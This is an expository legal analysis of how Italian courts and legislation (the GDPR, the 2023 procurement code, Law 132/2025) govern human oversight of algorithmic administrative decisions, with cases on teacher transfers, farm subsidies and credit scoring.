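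The principle of non-discrimination comes from recital 71 of the GDPR, one of the explanatory statements that precede its binding articles. Under that recital, an authority should use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures, correct inaccurate data and prevent discriminatory effects based on, for example, ethnic origin, religion, trade union membership or health. The Council treated non-discrimination as a separate requirement because a program can be knowable and still discriminate. It said that when this happens, the authority should correct the input data with the help of the people who instruct the machine.

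The transfer rules excluded the support teachers, so correcting the data would not have helped them. An official applying those rules by hand would have excluded them too. The only unequal treatment the Council found in these cases was unrelated to software.

### How the Council drew non-exclusivity from Article 22

The right in Article 22(1) of the GDPR applies when a decision based solely on automated processing has legal effects on a person or affects them in a similarly significant way, as a transfer to another region clearly does. The Council first distinguished automated processes that involve a person from those that leave everything to the algorithm, and read Article 22 as an express limit on the second kind. It concluded that someone must always answer for the decision and be able to check whether it is lawful and logical.

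The Council of State then stated as a general principle that the decision-making process must always include a human contribution capable of checking, confirming or rejecting the automated decision. The judges compared this to the "human in the loop" model in engineering, in which the machine must interact with a person to produce its result.

The Council also relied on sources outside the GDPR. In a February 2017 resolution on robotics, the European Parliament had warned that traditional liability rules would not be enough if a robot could make decisions autonomously, because they would not make it possible to identify who should pay for the damage. The Council used this warning to argue that the final decision must remain attributable to the authority the law makes responsible. It also mentioned *Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consult the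 COMPAS risk score when sentencing if it came with a written warning about its limits.

Article 22 itself is less absolute than the principle the Council took from it. Its second paragraph permits a fully automated decision that is:

- necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and whoever controls the data;
- authorised by EU or national law, which must also lay down suitable measures to protect the person's rights;
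- based on the person's explicit consent.

In the first and third cases, the person keeps at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

The Council did not mention any of this. Laviola thinks it might have been useful to do so, because authorities will rely on automation more and more and need to know when it is lawful. The omission also means that the Council's version of the rule protects people better than the article it comes from, because the Council requires a human contribution "in any case", which is more than EU law requires.

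It would probably have made no difference to the teachers. The ministry might have tried the contract exception, since teachers work under contracts, but it would have had to show that full automation was necessary, and a teacher could still have demanded human intervention. Consent would have been a weak argument, because people who must use an automated system to get a permanent job or move closer to their families are hardly free to refuse. No law had authorised fully automated transfers either.

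The second exception matters most for future procedures, and France provides an example of how it can work. When the French parliament adapted its data protection law to the GDPR, the Constitutional Council reviewed the rules on automated administrative decisions. According to Laviola, its ruling of June 2018 allows an authority to base an individual decision solely on an algorithm if it says so in the decision, explains the algorithm's main features on request, and does not use an algorithm whose workings it would have to keep secret. Authorities may not rely solely on a self-learning system that rewrites its own rules without their control and validation.

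The Italian parliament could probably do the same despite the principle of non-exclusivity, although the Lazio court's references to the Constitution suggested that it could not. The Council derived the principle from an EU regulation that expressly leaves room for national laws. It also said that the official in charge cannot be a machine "in the absence of express provisions", which suggests that legislation could allow it. The extra protection is therefore probably a default rule that Parliament could replace with suitable safeguards of its own.

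### The strict version and the new conditions compared

| | Strict version (TAR Lazio, 2018) | Conditions (Council of State, 2019–2020) |
|---|---|---|
| What is forbidden | Leaving the investigation and decision to software, however accurate | Using a program that nobody can explain, that no person can overrule or that discriminates |
| What must be shown | That an official investigated the case and decided it | How the program works, and that its operations comply with the law |
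| Who bears the burden | The court never said, but proof that the program worked well could not save the decision | The authority |
| What the judge reviews | Whether a person ran the procedure | The program, the data, the rule behind it and the result |

Judges may have more to do under the new test. The Lazio court could decide a case without looking at the program, and did so in May 2019. Under the Council's approach, a court may have to work out whether a ministry's contractor has translated a collective agreement correctly into COBOL. In practice the Council avoided this work, because the ministry bore the burden of proof and had explained so little that there was nothing to examine. If an authority produced 400 pages of documentation, a teacher would find it much harder to challenge and would probably need an expert to respond.

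### Reversal or continuity

Galetta and D'Ancona write that the Council "corrected" the Lazio court's approach. They cite no. 2270, but that appeal came from a ruling against the teachers, so the description fits no. 8472 much better. In no. 8472, the Council reviewed the strict version of the rule and replaced its reasoning. Laviola also sees a contrast between a restrictive Lazio section and a Council that mostly limited itself to setting criteria for the use of algorithms.

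Ferrara sees only a slight difference between the two courts. He argues that even under no. 2270 a human being remains *dominus*, because people write the rule and the machine merely applies it. On this view, discretion moves to an earlier stage, where judges can still identify and review it.

He is right about what the Council said, but the Lazio section had rejected this same argument, so the April judgment, taken alone, did conflict with that section's view. If human control can consist entirely of writing the program, the ministry had exercised it in 2016, and its only fault was not disclosing the program.

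Ferrara's article appeared on 1 December 2019, twelve days before no. 8472, the judgment that best supports his argument. In that judgment the Council described the algorithm as an "organisational module" and a tool for the procedure and the investigation, subject to the usual checks. It also required that a person be able to reject the result in the individual case. Both points are much closer to the instrumentality principle than anything in no. 2270. The Council's conduct in 2017 also supports Ferrara. To correct the Bari teachers' cases, it told the ministry to re-examine them without the automatisms.

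In April 2019 the Council was willing to do without a person in serial procedures, provided the software exercised no discretion. In December it allowed algorithms in discretionary decisions but again required human involvement, so it did not move steadily away from the strict version of the rule.

Suppose the ministry had published the program with a readable explanation, told each teacher why she had been placed where she was, and given an official the power to correct mistakes before the list became final. This would very probably have been lawful under the Council's conditions, but still unlawful under the strict version of the principle, because the program would have carried out the investigation. Large authorities can realistically build such a system, so "more apparent than real" understates what changed. The principle still requires an official to be responsible for the decision,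 but it no longer reserves the investigation for officials.

The Lazio court had insisted that someone listen to teachers before deciding on their posts. The Council of State quoted the Charter's duty to hear people first, but it identified transparency as the fundamental safeguard and did not ask whether anyone at the ministry had listened. A teacher could now demand to know why a colleague had been given a particular post, but it was much less clear that she could insist on speaking to an official before the post was assigned.

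## What the human official must do when an algorithm is used

The Council of State wanted a person to be able to check an automated decision and reject it, but it did not explain how that person should work. The regional court for Campania, in Naples, gave more detail in judgment no. 7003 of 14 November 2022, on subsidies for mountain farms. The judges wrote that the official must be able to intervene at any time, both to talk to the person affected and to check the data before the program processes them, and so keep constant control of the procedure. *I sistemi di intelligenza artificiale nella giurisprudenza amministrativa* (Benelli, 2025) reprints the main passages of the judgment.

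### From the input data to the signed decision

Together with Law 241/1990 and the Council's rulings, the Naples judgment produces a series of duties, which fall at different stages.

| Stage | Duty | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Before the authority adopts the program | Choose the criteria, test the program and keep it up to date | Council of State no. 2270; TAR Campania no. 7003 |
| When the procedure opens | Name the official in charge and notify the people affected | Law 241/1990, Arts. 5, 7 and 8 |
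| Before the program runs | Check the input data | Law 241/1990, Art. 6; TAR Campania no. 7003 |
| Before anyone relies on an output | Understand the rule that the program applies | Council of State nos. 8472 and 881 |
| Before the decision | Hear the person and evaluate what they submit | Law 241/1990, Art. 10; TAR Campania no. 7003 |
| Once there is an output | Compare it with the case, then confirm or reject it | Council of State nos. 8472 and 881; TAR Campania no. 7003 |
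| In the decision | Give reasons that the person can understand | Law 241/1990, Art. 3; TAR Campania no. 7003 |

The first duty arises when the algorithm is designed, and it belongs to the authority as a whole, since the official who handles a file may have joined the office years after someone else wrote the program. The Naples judges thought the design stage especially important because an authority exercises its discretion when it chooses the parameters and decides how to combine them. They concluded that the safeguards must already apply then. Calvara (2022), in *Provvedimento algoritmico*, takes this to mean that an authority cannot give adequate reasons without explaining how it built the algorithm. It is harder to see how the right to a hearing could move to that stage, since nobody has applied yet.

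The later steps depend on one another. In an invented example, a subsidy is available for land with a slope of at least 20%. The official first confirms that the applicant farms the plot and that the slope in the database matches the survey. If someone has typed 12% for a plot that slopes 21%, the program will apply the rule correctly and refuse the payment. An entry of 12% is not suspicious in itself, so the official has reason to recheck it only if they know the threshold. The farmer could also point out the mistake, but only if the authority has told her the rule and given her time to reply. The official would then reject the refusal, correct the entry and run the program again.

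The official may reject an output but may not pick a different figure. In a bound decision like this one, the official may depart from the program only if the data were wrong or the program misapplied the rule. A farmer whose land slopes 19% gets nothing, even if the official is sympathetic. In a discretionary decision, the official must also ask whether the weights the authority chose in advance suit the particular case.

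Law 241/1990 assigns these duties to a named person because the commission whose drafts preceded the law wanted to end the "anonymity" of administrative work, as Sforna (2023) recalls in *Le garanzie di conoscibilità degli algoritmi*. The Naples court held that an authority must always identify the official in charge, even when software makes part of the decision.

### The mountain-farming subsidy

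AGEA, the agency that pays agricultural subsidies, had granted an allowance to the owner of a large farm in the mountains of the province of Salerno. The allowance, from Campania's 2014–2020 rural development programme, compensated farmers for the extra costs of working in the mountains. Tomassi gives the amounts as €23,729.84 for 2018 and €19,709.67 for 2019. AGEA had calculated them from the altitude and slope of the land, using a formula published in the calls for applications, so a farmer who knew those two values could check the result.

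AGEA later reopened both payments and recalculated them with what it called a "new algorithm". It told the farmer in two notices that it had paid too much, so the farmer owed it money. This time it published neither the parameters nor the formula.

The farmer complained that AGEA had given no reasons and had not let the farmer contribute before the recalculation. The farmer argued that a proper hearing might have prevented the recalculation, or at least its anomalies. According to Sforna, the farmer also complained that AGEA had changed the rules of the call after the event and had in effect revoked its earlier decisions without following the rules on revocation.

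The court upheld the complaints about reasons and participation, and annulled the notices. It found two gaps in the reasons. First, AGEA had not said which legal provisions allowed it to reopen the payments retroactively. It had referred only in general terms to the legislation in force, European Commission guidance and a different method of calculating reductions and penalties. Second, AGEA had not identified the new algorithm or explained how it worked in terms that someone without technical training could follow. The judges held that a complex calculation strengthens the duty to give reasons. The administrative courts' own newsletter, Giustizia amministrativa (2022), includes this point in its summary of the case.

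To defend the recalculation, an official would have needed to name the rule that had changed, set out the old and new calculations side by side, and let the farmer comment before AGEA asked for the money back, none of which requires programming. The judges did not find that the new formula was wrong, so AGEA could presumably try again with proper reasons and a hearing.

The judges also did not annul the notices on the ground that nobody had checked the output. Their passages on human control therefore go further than the case required, although the control they describe includes the hearing that AGEA skipped.

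The judges accepted that software may supplement and serve a human decision and, in procedures with little discretion, may also have a "partly decisional" function. The strict version of the instrumentality principle had ruled out this second use. In both cases the authority must keep the protections of Law 241/1990 in full, including the named official, the duty to give reasons and the right to take part, and must respect non-exclusivity. The TAR for Lazio still repeated the older view in judgment no. 8808, also from 2022, stating that an authority may not replace human activity with an impersonal kind that is not really activity at all.

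AGEA's subsidy is probably a good example of what the Naples court had in mind. Once someone has verified the altitude and slope, a formula can set the amount, but an official still has to adopt the result and take responsibility for it. The word "partly" is vague, though. If the amount is the only thing in dispute and the program sets it, the official has little left to decide. In procedures with more discretion, the judges did not forbid algorithms, but their wording suggests that a program may only assist.

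They also praised algorithms for always producing the same result from the same inputs, which in their view removes any subjectivity. Tomassi objects that this is true only of deterministic programs. A simpler limit is that people can replace the calculation. People at AGEA did so in this case, and the same farm had two different results for the same two years.

Mattoscio (2023), in *Focus sentenze G.A. su decisioni algoritmiche*, attributes the judgment to the Council of State, but the newsletter lists it under the third section of the Naples court. This misattribution makes the phrase about partly decisional software look like the position of Italy's highest administrative court. Mattoscio also writes that a fully automated decision would be unconstitutional in itself. This view is closer to the Lazio rulings of 2018 than to the reasoning of the Naples judges, who based non-exclusivity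 on Article 22 of the GDPR.

### Officials who cannot read the software

An official cannot compare an output with a rule they do not understand. Sforna points out that officials who are supposed to control these systems need some mathematical and computing knowledge, which neither the Naples court nor the earlier rulings discussed. She warns that without these skills, people will gradually drop out of automated procedures. Mattoscio also calls for more expertise within the administration, so that officials can correct a system as well as understand it.

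How much the official needs to know depends on the program. An official could have checked AGEA's first formula with the land records and a calculator. To check one placement in the ministry's teacher transfers, the official would have needed the scores and preferences of everyone competing for the same posts, and the order in which the program processed them. The official would not have had to read the code in either case if someone had described the rule accurately in ordinary language.

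Machine learning is harder to control in this way, as Mattoscio notes. In judgment no. 7891 of 2021, the Council of State described artificial intelligence as software that constantly works out new criteria for drawing inferences from data. If a system does this while an authority is using it, an official who understood it at first may not understand it months later. Many systems stop learning before they are used, but these are hard to control because nobody can state the rule in a form that an official could apply by hand.

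### Code that stays with the supplier

Sometimes the authority itself does not have the source code. In judgment no. 4857 of 2025, on public procurement, the Council of State explained that an authority may buy full ownership of a program or, for technical and economic reasons, only the right to use it. If it buys only the right to use it, the supplier keeps exclusive rights over the source code and can refuse to show it to third parties. The judges thought disclosure would seriously endanger the supplier's business without giving the person requesting it what they needed for their defence.

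This differs sharply from the Council's earlier rejection of software firms' confidentiality claims, but the 2025 judgment partly reconciles the two positions. The judges saw a clear legal preference for access over intellectual property when an algorithm makes the decision, but did not apply the same rules when it only supports a decision that remains "strictly" human.

The ruling concerned access by outsiders, but it also affects the official. An authority with only a right of use may be unable to inspect the program it uses. The official can still check the inputs and compare the result with the file. But if the inputs are right and the result still seems wrong, the official has to ask the supplier for an explanation and cannot independently test the answer. An authority can address this when it negotiates the contract, but the official who later handles the files has to work within its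 terms.

### Three minutes for each case

Some offices will have the code and the expertise but too many results to review. Suppose a program produces 10,000 results and an official spends three minutes on each. The review takes 500 hours, or about fourteen weeks for one person working 36 hours a week. In three minutes the official can open the file and see whether anything looks odd, but has no time to compare the slope with a survey, read the farmer's objections and write a reply.

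The office could check a random sample more carefully instead. If 1% of the results are wrong, a sample of 300 files has about a 95% chance of containing at least one error, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.95. Checking them at ten minutes each takes 50 hours. This is a good way to detect a fault in the program or the data, but on average the sample will include only three of the hundred people with wrong results. Unless the office traces the fault to its cause, the other 97 have to notice the mistake themselves.

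The courts ask for a human contribution "capable" of checking, confirming or rejecting the decision. This could mean that an official must check every result, or only that an official must be able to. The second reading is more realistic in a mass procedure. But then nobody will look at most of the files, and protection depends on people noticing that their result is wrong and objecting. The farmer in the AGEA case could hardly have done so without knowing the formula.

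### Whether reviewers correct the output

An official with enough time, knowledge and access may still accept whatever the program proposes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. The EU's AI Act also uses the term, and requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to stay aware of the tendency.

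In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) examined human oversight in hiring and lending. They ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, and added interviews and workshops. Participants made decisions with recommendations from an AI system that either was or was not programmed to be fair. According to the EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission team that ran the study, participants were just as likely to follow the fair system as the other one. The fair system reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it.

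In this experiment, human review did not filter out the unfair advice. The reviewers may not have been careless, since discrimination often shows up only across many cases, and someone who sees one application at a time may have no way to detect it. An official who reviews individual files has the same problem, so the authority also needs someone to examine the results as a whole.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra work, and when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. Officials who have to give reasons only when they depart from the program face a similar obstacle. Requiring a short explanation whether or not they follow the program would remove some of the temptation to accept its output.

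Reviewers may also intervene in the wrong cases. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, cites a finding by Sele and Chugunova that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate.

Other research finds that people trust algorithms too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the West Point military academy. The public followed wrong advice from a decision-support system in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, but both groups more often rejected correct advice. In the harder rounds, the researchers hid one feature completely so that participants could not check the advice by eye. The cadets' lower figure might suggest that training helps, but cadets differ from the general public in many other ways.

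*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, reports that judges in one trial followed a risk assessment tool's recommendations 70% of the time, while several other studies found frequent overrides. Some judges did better than the algorithm. But Stevenson and Doleac found in 2024 that a defendant's race, age, marital status and employment predicted when judges would depart from the algorithm's advice at sentencing, and that being black was associated with a longer sentence. Officials who are free to reject an output can correct its mistakes, but they can also do harm by acting on their own biases.

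The same review describes a 2019 laboratory experiment by Green and Chen. Participants who saw algorithmic recommendations made more accurate predictions than those who did not, but the algorithm alone was more accurate than either group. The review also cites a meta-analysis that rates the evidence from 22 observational studies as weak, because more than half of them had a serious risk of bias.

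An authority can learn little about the quality of its reviewers' work from the share of outputs they accept. If 95% of the results are correct, an official who accepts 95% may have found every error or none. The authority would have to measure how often its officials reject wrong results and how often they keep correct ones. One way is to slip files with known errors into the workload. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training that includes such cases. It also lists conditions for effective oversight: reviewers must know that they may override the system, must not suffer in their careers for doing so when the office has throughput targets, and must see the system's confidence and limits when they decide.

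Most of this evidence comes from recruiters, bankers, judges and experimental participants making predictions or judgements, whereas Italian courts have mostly dealt with programs that apply a written rule. An official can more easily check whether a plot slopes 12% or 21% than whether a defendant will reoffend, because the slope is recorded in a document. The findings are therefore a stronger warning about machine learning than about programs like AGEA's, although extra work probably affects corrections in both cases.

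### When a score is already the decision

If reviewers nearly always follow the software's output, it is doubtful whether the software is still only an aid. The EU Court of Justice faced this question in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a private German company that predicts whether people will repay loans (C-634/21). SCHUFA bases each prediction on the past behaviour of people with similar characteristics, and passes the resulting credit score to its business partners.

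In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and its partners made the actual decisions, which in Italian terms was a claim to be merely auxiliary.

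The Court rejected this. The judges read "decision" in Article 22 of the GDPR broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling, so it rested on automated processing alone. To show that the score significantly affected people, the judges relied on the referring German court's finding that the bank almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. They concluded that if a bank draws strongly on a score, establishing the score is itself an automated decision. Article 22 then prohibits it unless an exception applies, even if the person affected has not invoked the prohibition.

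The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic, and the bank could not explain that logic because it generally did not know it. The customer could then be unable to get an explanation from either.

Verfassungsblog (2023) emphasises that the outcome depended on a factual finding about how lenders behaved. The same score might not be a decision if a bank used it as one factor among several and often lent to people with low scores. Whether software is auxiliary therefore depends on how people use its output, and its description in a contract or set of rules is not decisive.

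Suppose an Italian town buys a score that predicts which applicants for public housing will fall behind with the rent. An official signs every decision, but officials refuse nearly everyone who scores below 40. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the supplier's calculation would probably count as the decision. Under the strict version of the instrumentality principle, the town could point to the official formally in charge. The EU court's approach lets a judge examine how much the score determined the outcome, even when an official signed the decision.

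The Court was worried about a gap that arose because one company calculated the score and another used it. An authority that runs its own program owes the explanation itself, so the same reasoning is less certain to apply. Frequent agreement with a program also does not prove that an official defers to it blindly. An official who checks nursery fees against a simple income limit should agree with the program almost every time. To tell justified agreement from blind deference, a judge would need to know what the official did before agreeing, for instance from a record of the data they checked, the objections they considered and the outputs they rejected.

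The ruling also makes the Council of State's 2025 distinction harder to apply. If people have weaker rights of access to software that merely supports a decision, an authority has a reason to describe its program as support. The Council limited that category to cases where the decision remains strictly human, and after SCHUFA a judge has good reason to check whether this is true in practice.

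## Auxiliary status in legislation: the 2023 procurement code and the 2025 AI law

For years, officials had to infer these duties from court judgments, but two pieces of legislation now describe the human role directly. Article 30 of the public contracts code (Legislative Decree 36/2023) covers automation in public procurement and closely follows the Council of State. Article 14 of Law 132 of 23 September 2025, Italy's first general law on artificial intelligence, covers AI throughout the public administration. It reuses vocabulary from the Lazio court's 2018 case law, so it may have partly restored the strict rule.

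### Article 30 of the procurement code

Under the first paragraph, public buyers must automate their activities "where possible" to become more efficient, using technologies that include AI and distributed ledgers (shared databases such as blockchains). Article 19(7) of the code repeats the instruction for evaluating bids. Galetta and D'Ancona conclude that the code encourages algorithmic decisions as well as permitting them, which is the opposite of the Lazio court's starting position.

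The phrase "where possible" gives buyers some discretion over what to automate. A program can name the winner if ten firms bid to supply printer paper and price is the only criterion, but a contract for school meals requires somebody to compare menus. The code does not limit automation to price-only contracts. Galetta and D'Ancona infer from its mention of AI that it also allows automation in discretionary decisions, and they call the combination of automation and AI uncharted territory.

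The second paragraph requires an authority that buys or develops the software to ensure that the source code is available, along with the documentation and anything else needed to understand how the program works. Its tender documents must also require the supplier to correct errors and unwanted effects of automation. With a clause like this, the Gilda union's engineers might not have had to search for missing files.

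The requirement that the code be "available" is hard to reconcile with the Council of State's judgment no. 4857 of 2025, which accepted that an authority may buy only a right of use and leave the code with its supplier. Perhaps "available" means only that the authority can inspect the code in confidence, while competitors cannot. But an authority that has bought a licence without any right of inspection would not meet even this weaker requirement.

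The third paragraph turns the Council's three conditions into legislation:

- **Knowability and comprehensibility.** Every business has a right to know about automated decision-making that concerns it, and to receive meaningful information about the logic used.
- **Non-exclusivity.** The decision-making process must include a human contribution able to control, validate or refute the automated decision.
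- **Non-discrimination.** The authority must take technical and organisational measures to prevent discriminatory effects on businesses.

These principles mostly repeat those in no. 8472, but they also protect companies. The Council had relied heavily on the GDPR, which protects only natural persons, and most bidders are companies. A cleaning firm that loses a contract because of an algorithm's decision can invoke Article 30 of the procurement code, though not Article 22 of the GDPR.

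The third principle matters most for machine learning. If a region trains a program on its past contract awards, and few firms from elsewhere have won, the program could give those firms lower marks even though nobody designed it to use a firm's location. The fourth paragraph of Article 30 adds a duty to correct inaccurate data and to prevent discrimination against individuals, for instance because of their nationality, religion or health. The fifth requires authorities to list on their websites the technologies they use.

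Galetta and D'Ancona suggest that non-exclusivity may require each authority to have an internal "algorithm manager" who can explain the system to bidders. They reason that an official who can explain a decision can also reasonably confirm or reject it. However, explaining a result is different from checking it. An official might be able to explain why a program ranked one firm first without having opened the second-placed firm's file.

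Some scholars, including Carloni, think authorities could apply Article 30 well beyond procurement. That would have given Italy a general rule on automated decisions. Parliament instead wrote a separate rule in 2025 that covers only AI.

### The wording of Article 14

The Gazzetta Ufficiale published Law 132/2025 under the title *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025). Article 14, which has four short paragraphs, has been in force since 10 October 2025.

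The first paragraph gives the reasons for using AI: more efficient administration, shorter procedures, and more and better services. Authorities must ensure that the people affected can know how the AI works and trace its use. Under the second paragraph, AI serves "an instrumental and supporting function" in the activity that leads to formal administrative decisions. It must leave the person free to decide, and that person "remains solely responsible" for the decisions and procedures in which AI is used. Under the third, authorities must adopt technical, organisational and training measures so that staff use AI responsibly. The fourth requires them to do all this with their existing staff, equipment and money.

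The second paragraph closely resembles the Lazio court's formula, under which software could have only "an instrumental and merely auxiliary role" while the official remained *dominus* of the procedure. Both texts use the word "instrumental", limit the technology to a helping role and put a person in charge, but they also differ considerably.

Article 14 omits the Lazio court's word "merely" and does not forbid AI to act as a surrogate for human activity. More importantly, the court reserved the investigation for an official, while Article 14 protects the person's power to decide and does not say who must investigate. The article also omits the court's clause ruling out even perfect software as a replacement for the official, and opens instead with the benefits of AI.

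The phrase "solely responsible" is new, and it prevents an authority from defending a decision by blaming the system. Taken literally, it also makes one person answerable for errors in a program that the supplier may not let them inspect. A more sensible reading is that it settles who answers for the administrative act and leaves the authority free to recover its losses from the supplier. The article doesn't say which person it means. Under Law 241/1990, the official in charge may run the procedure while someone else takes the decision, so responsibility for "decisions and procedures" may fall on two people.

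The fourth paragraph may affect daily practice the most, because it gives an office that buys an AI system no extra money for training or reviewers. If the system doubles the number of applications the office processes, the same officials will have half as long to consider each one.

### Non-exclusivity under another name, or a stricter rule

The chapter by Galetta and D'Ancona suggests two interpretations of the law. D'Ancona, who wrote the section on legal requirements, reads Article 14 as codifying the principle of non-exclusivity already found in the case law. Galetta, who wrote the opening sections, says the law confirms the "traditional" view that technology serves human decision-makers. The chapter does not present these interpretations as rivals, but they could lead to different results.

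A housing office might use an AI system that drafts refusals during the day and sends them at midnight unless an official stops them. An official can stop any refusal, so the office could argue that it respects non-exclusivity. But if AI may only support a person who decides, the system breaks that rule, because most refusals go out without anyone deciding on them.

The law's history does not settle the question. Manganaro notes that the law followed a long parliamentary debate and a body of administrative case law, so Parliament could have meant to confirm what the Council of State had decided. But Parliament could have copied the Council's formula, which had been in the procurement code for two years, and instead it chose words that resemble the ones the Council had moved away from.

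Two other provisions support D'Ancona's interpretation. Under Article 1(2), courts must interpret the law consistently with the EU AI Act, the 2024 regulation that sets common rules for AI systems. Under Article 3(5), the law creates no duties for AI systems beyond those in the Act. The Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk, and does not generally prohibit them from making decisions. If Article 14 prohibited every authority from letting AI decide, it would arguably create a new duty, which Article 3(5) rules out.

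This objection is serious but not decisive. Article 3(5) concerns duties for AI systems and models, whereas Article 14 governs how officials exercise public power, something Italian courts were regulating long before the AI Act. If Article 3(5) cancelled every rule that went further than the Act, Article 14(2) would have almost no effect on ordinary, low-risk systems, although it applies to all AI in the administration.

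The rest of Law 132 gives a better idea of what Parliament meant by "support". Article 7 allows AI to support diagnosis and the choice of treatment, but always leaves the decision to doctors. Under Article 10, a new national health platform will give doctors "non-binding suggestions".

Article 13, on the professions, allows lawyers, architects and other professionals to use AI only for instrumental and supporting activities, "with prevalence" of their own intellectual work. Parliament could have required human work to predominate for officials too, but it did not.

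The best interpretation therefore lies between the Lazio court's rule and the Council's. A person must actually take each decision in which an authority uses AI, so a power to intervene is not enough. But AI may do much of the preparatory work, including work that the Lazio court reserved for officials. In the housing office, the system could collect the documents, calculate the family's income and propose a refusal, but an official would then have to adopt or reject the proposal.

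### What Article 15 reserves for judges

Article 15 shows what a stronger rule looks like. When courts use AI, only the judge may decide:

- what the law means and how it applies to the case;
- what the facts are and how much weight the evidence deserves;
- which measures to adopt, such as judgments and orders.

The second item covers much of what the Lazio court wanted to protect for teachers. A judge may not let a program decide which of two witnesses to believe, even if the judge then reads and signs the result. The Ministry of Justice regulates the use of AI to organise court services, simplify judicial work and handle related administrative tasks. Until Italy has fully implemented the AI Act, testing or using AI in the ordinary courts also requires the ministry's authorisation.

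Article 15 demands considerably more than non-exclusivity, though D'Ancona sees it as another application of that principle. Non-exclusivity requires a human contribution capable of rejecting an output, so a program may still assess the evidence first, which Article 15 rules out by reserving that assessment for the judge. If the two articles meant the same thing, it would also be hard to explain why Parliament listed the steps of a judge's reasoning in Article 15 and mentioned only a supporting function in the other.

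The contrast weakens any claim that Article 14 fully restores the strict version. Parliament had wording available that reserved the facts, the law and the decision to humans, but applied it only to judges. There are good constitutional reasons for treating judges differently, above all their independence.

The boundary is less clear in practice than in the legislation. A program that shortens a 600-page file to six pages simplifies judicial work, but it also selects the facts that the judge will see first. The same problem arises when an official reads a software-generated summary of an application, and Article 14 does not prevent it.

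### Whether the teachers' algorithm counts as AI

Article 14 applies only to artificial intelligence, and Article 2 of the law borrows its definition of an AI system from the AI Act. In short, it is an automated system that:

- operates with some degree of autonomy;
- may adapt after people start using it;
- infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions.

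Inference is the important element. The nursery-fee program does not infer anything, because somebody has already written down how to get from the input to the output. Accordingly, under one of the AI Act's recitals, the definition should not cover systems that automatically carry out rules defined solely by people.

The program that transferred the teachers in 2016 fits this exclusion well because its priorities came from a collective agreement. Its results may have surprised everyone, but only because it combined so many scores and preferences. If the ministry ran the same program today, Article 14 would probably not apply, even though the law echoes the rule that the Lazio court wrote because of that program.

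This is open to some doubt, because the same recital treats "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" as capable of inference, alongside machine learning. Galetta and Pinotti call the school software an expert system, and some expert systems use stored knowledge to reach conclusions that nobody wrote out in advance. The ministry's program, however, seems to have applied fixed priorities in a fixed order, which is more like sorting than reasoning.

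The Council of State made a similar distinction in judgment no. 7891 of 2021, in a dispute over a pacemaker tender. The tender gave points for an algorithm to prevent and treat irregular heartbeats, so the judges had to define "algorithm". They held that it is a finite series of clear instructions, which in a technological device serves to reduce human intervention. A traditional algorithm only applies the rules and parameters that people have set, while AI uses machine learning to find its own. A buyer who wanted a highly automated pacemaker therefore did not have to ask for AI.

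That definition is narrower than the AI Act's because it equates AI with machine learning. It also predates the Act and was written to interpret a tender, so it cannot determine what AI means in Law 132. Under either definition, though, a program that only ranks people by points is not AI.

Deterministic programs still come under Law 241/1990, the GDPR and the Council's 2019 conditions, and under Article 30 when authorities use them in procurement. It makes some sense to require more from the person when the software is harder to predict, but authorities may now dispute whether a program counts as AI. A supplier that advertised its product as "intelligent" to win the contract may describe it as ordinary calculation software when a citizen sues.

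Many systems will combine the two techniques. Suppose an AI tool reads teachers' scanned certificates and marks them valid or expired, and a deterministic program then ranks the teachers. Article 14 covers the first step, but it also makes the person responsible for any *procedure* in which an authority has used AI, so that person would also answer for the final ranking. This wording makes it harder for a ministry to split a system into small parts and argue that the AI decided nothing important.

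Italian authorities already use machine learning to choose whom to examine. According to Galetta and D'Ancona, the tax agency uses it to find suspicious patterns in taxpayers' data. The data protection authority requires qualified staff to assess each selected taxpayer's overall position before the agency calls that person in. It also penalised INPS, the social security agency, for using data mining software to score the credibility of workers' medical certificates. The stronger view is that Article 14 applies when an authority chooses someone for a check, since the check is a step towards a formal decision, such as a tax demand. An authority might argue that the article does not apply yet, because the choice is not itself a formal decision.

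### What has followed the 2025 law

Law 132 left many details to later decrees. The main one so far is Legislative Decree 179 of 7 October 2026, in force since 23 October. According to Studio Cataldi's *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act*, the decree has the digital agency, AgID, oversee the bodies that certify AI systems and makes the national cybersecurity agency, ACN, the general market surveillance authority. The data protection authority and the financial regulators supervise their own fields. The decree also contains protections for workers.

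The Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026) contains the government's draft, sent to parliament in July, and an explanatory report. The draft's article on public administrations put the responsible minister in charge of coordinating recruitment and training, but did not explain what an official must do before adopting an AI system's output.

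Another article in the draft, closer to the teachers' problem, prohibited employers from starting, changing or ending an employment relationship solely on the basis of automated processing by AI. A person with the necessary powers had to take the final decision and be able to re-examine the basis of the system's assessment and depart from that assessment with adequate reasons. Workers could ask for an intelligible explanation, and a dismissal that broke the rule would be void.

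Transferring a state teacher from Bari to Milan arguably changes an employment relationship, since state teachers have contracts. However, the explanatory report describes these guarantees as part of relations "between private parties", so it is doubtful that the drafters meant them to apply to ministries. The draft also required people to give reasons for departing from the system's output, which gave busy managers an incentive to agree with it.

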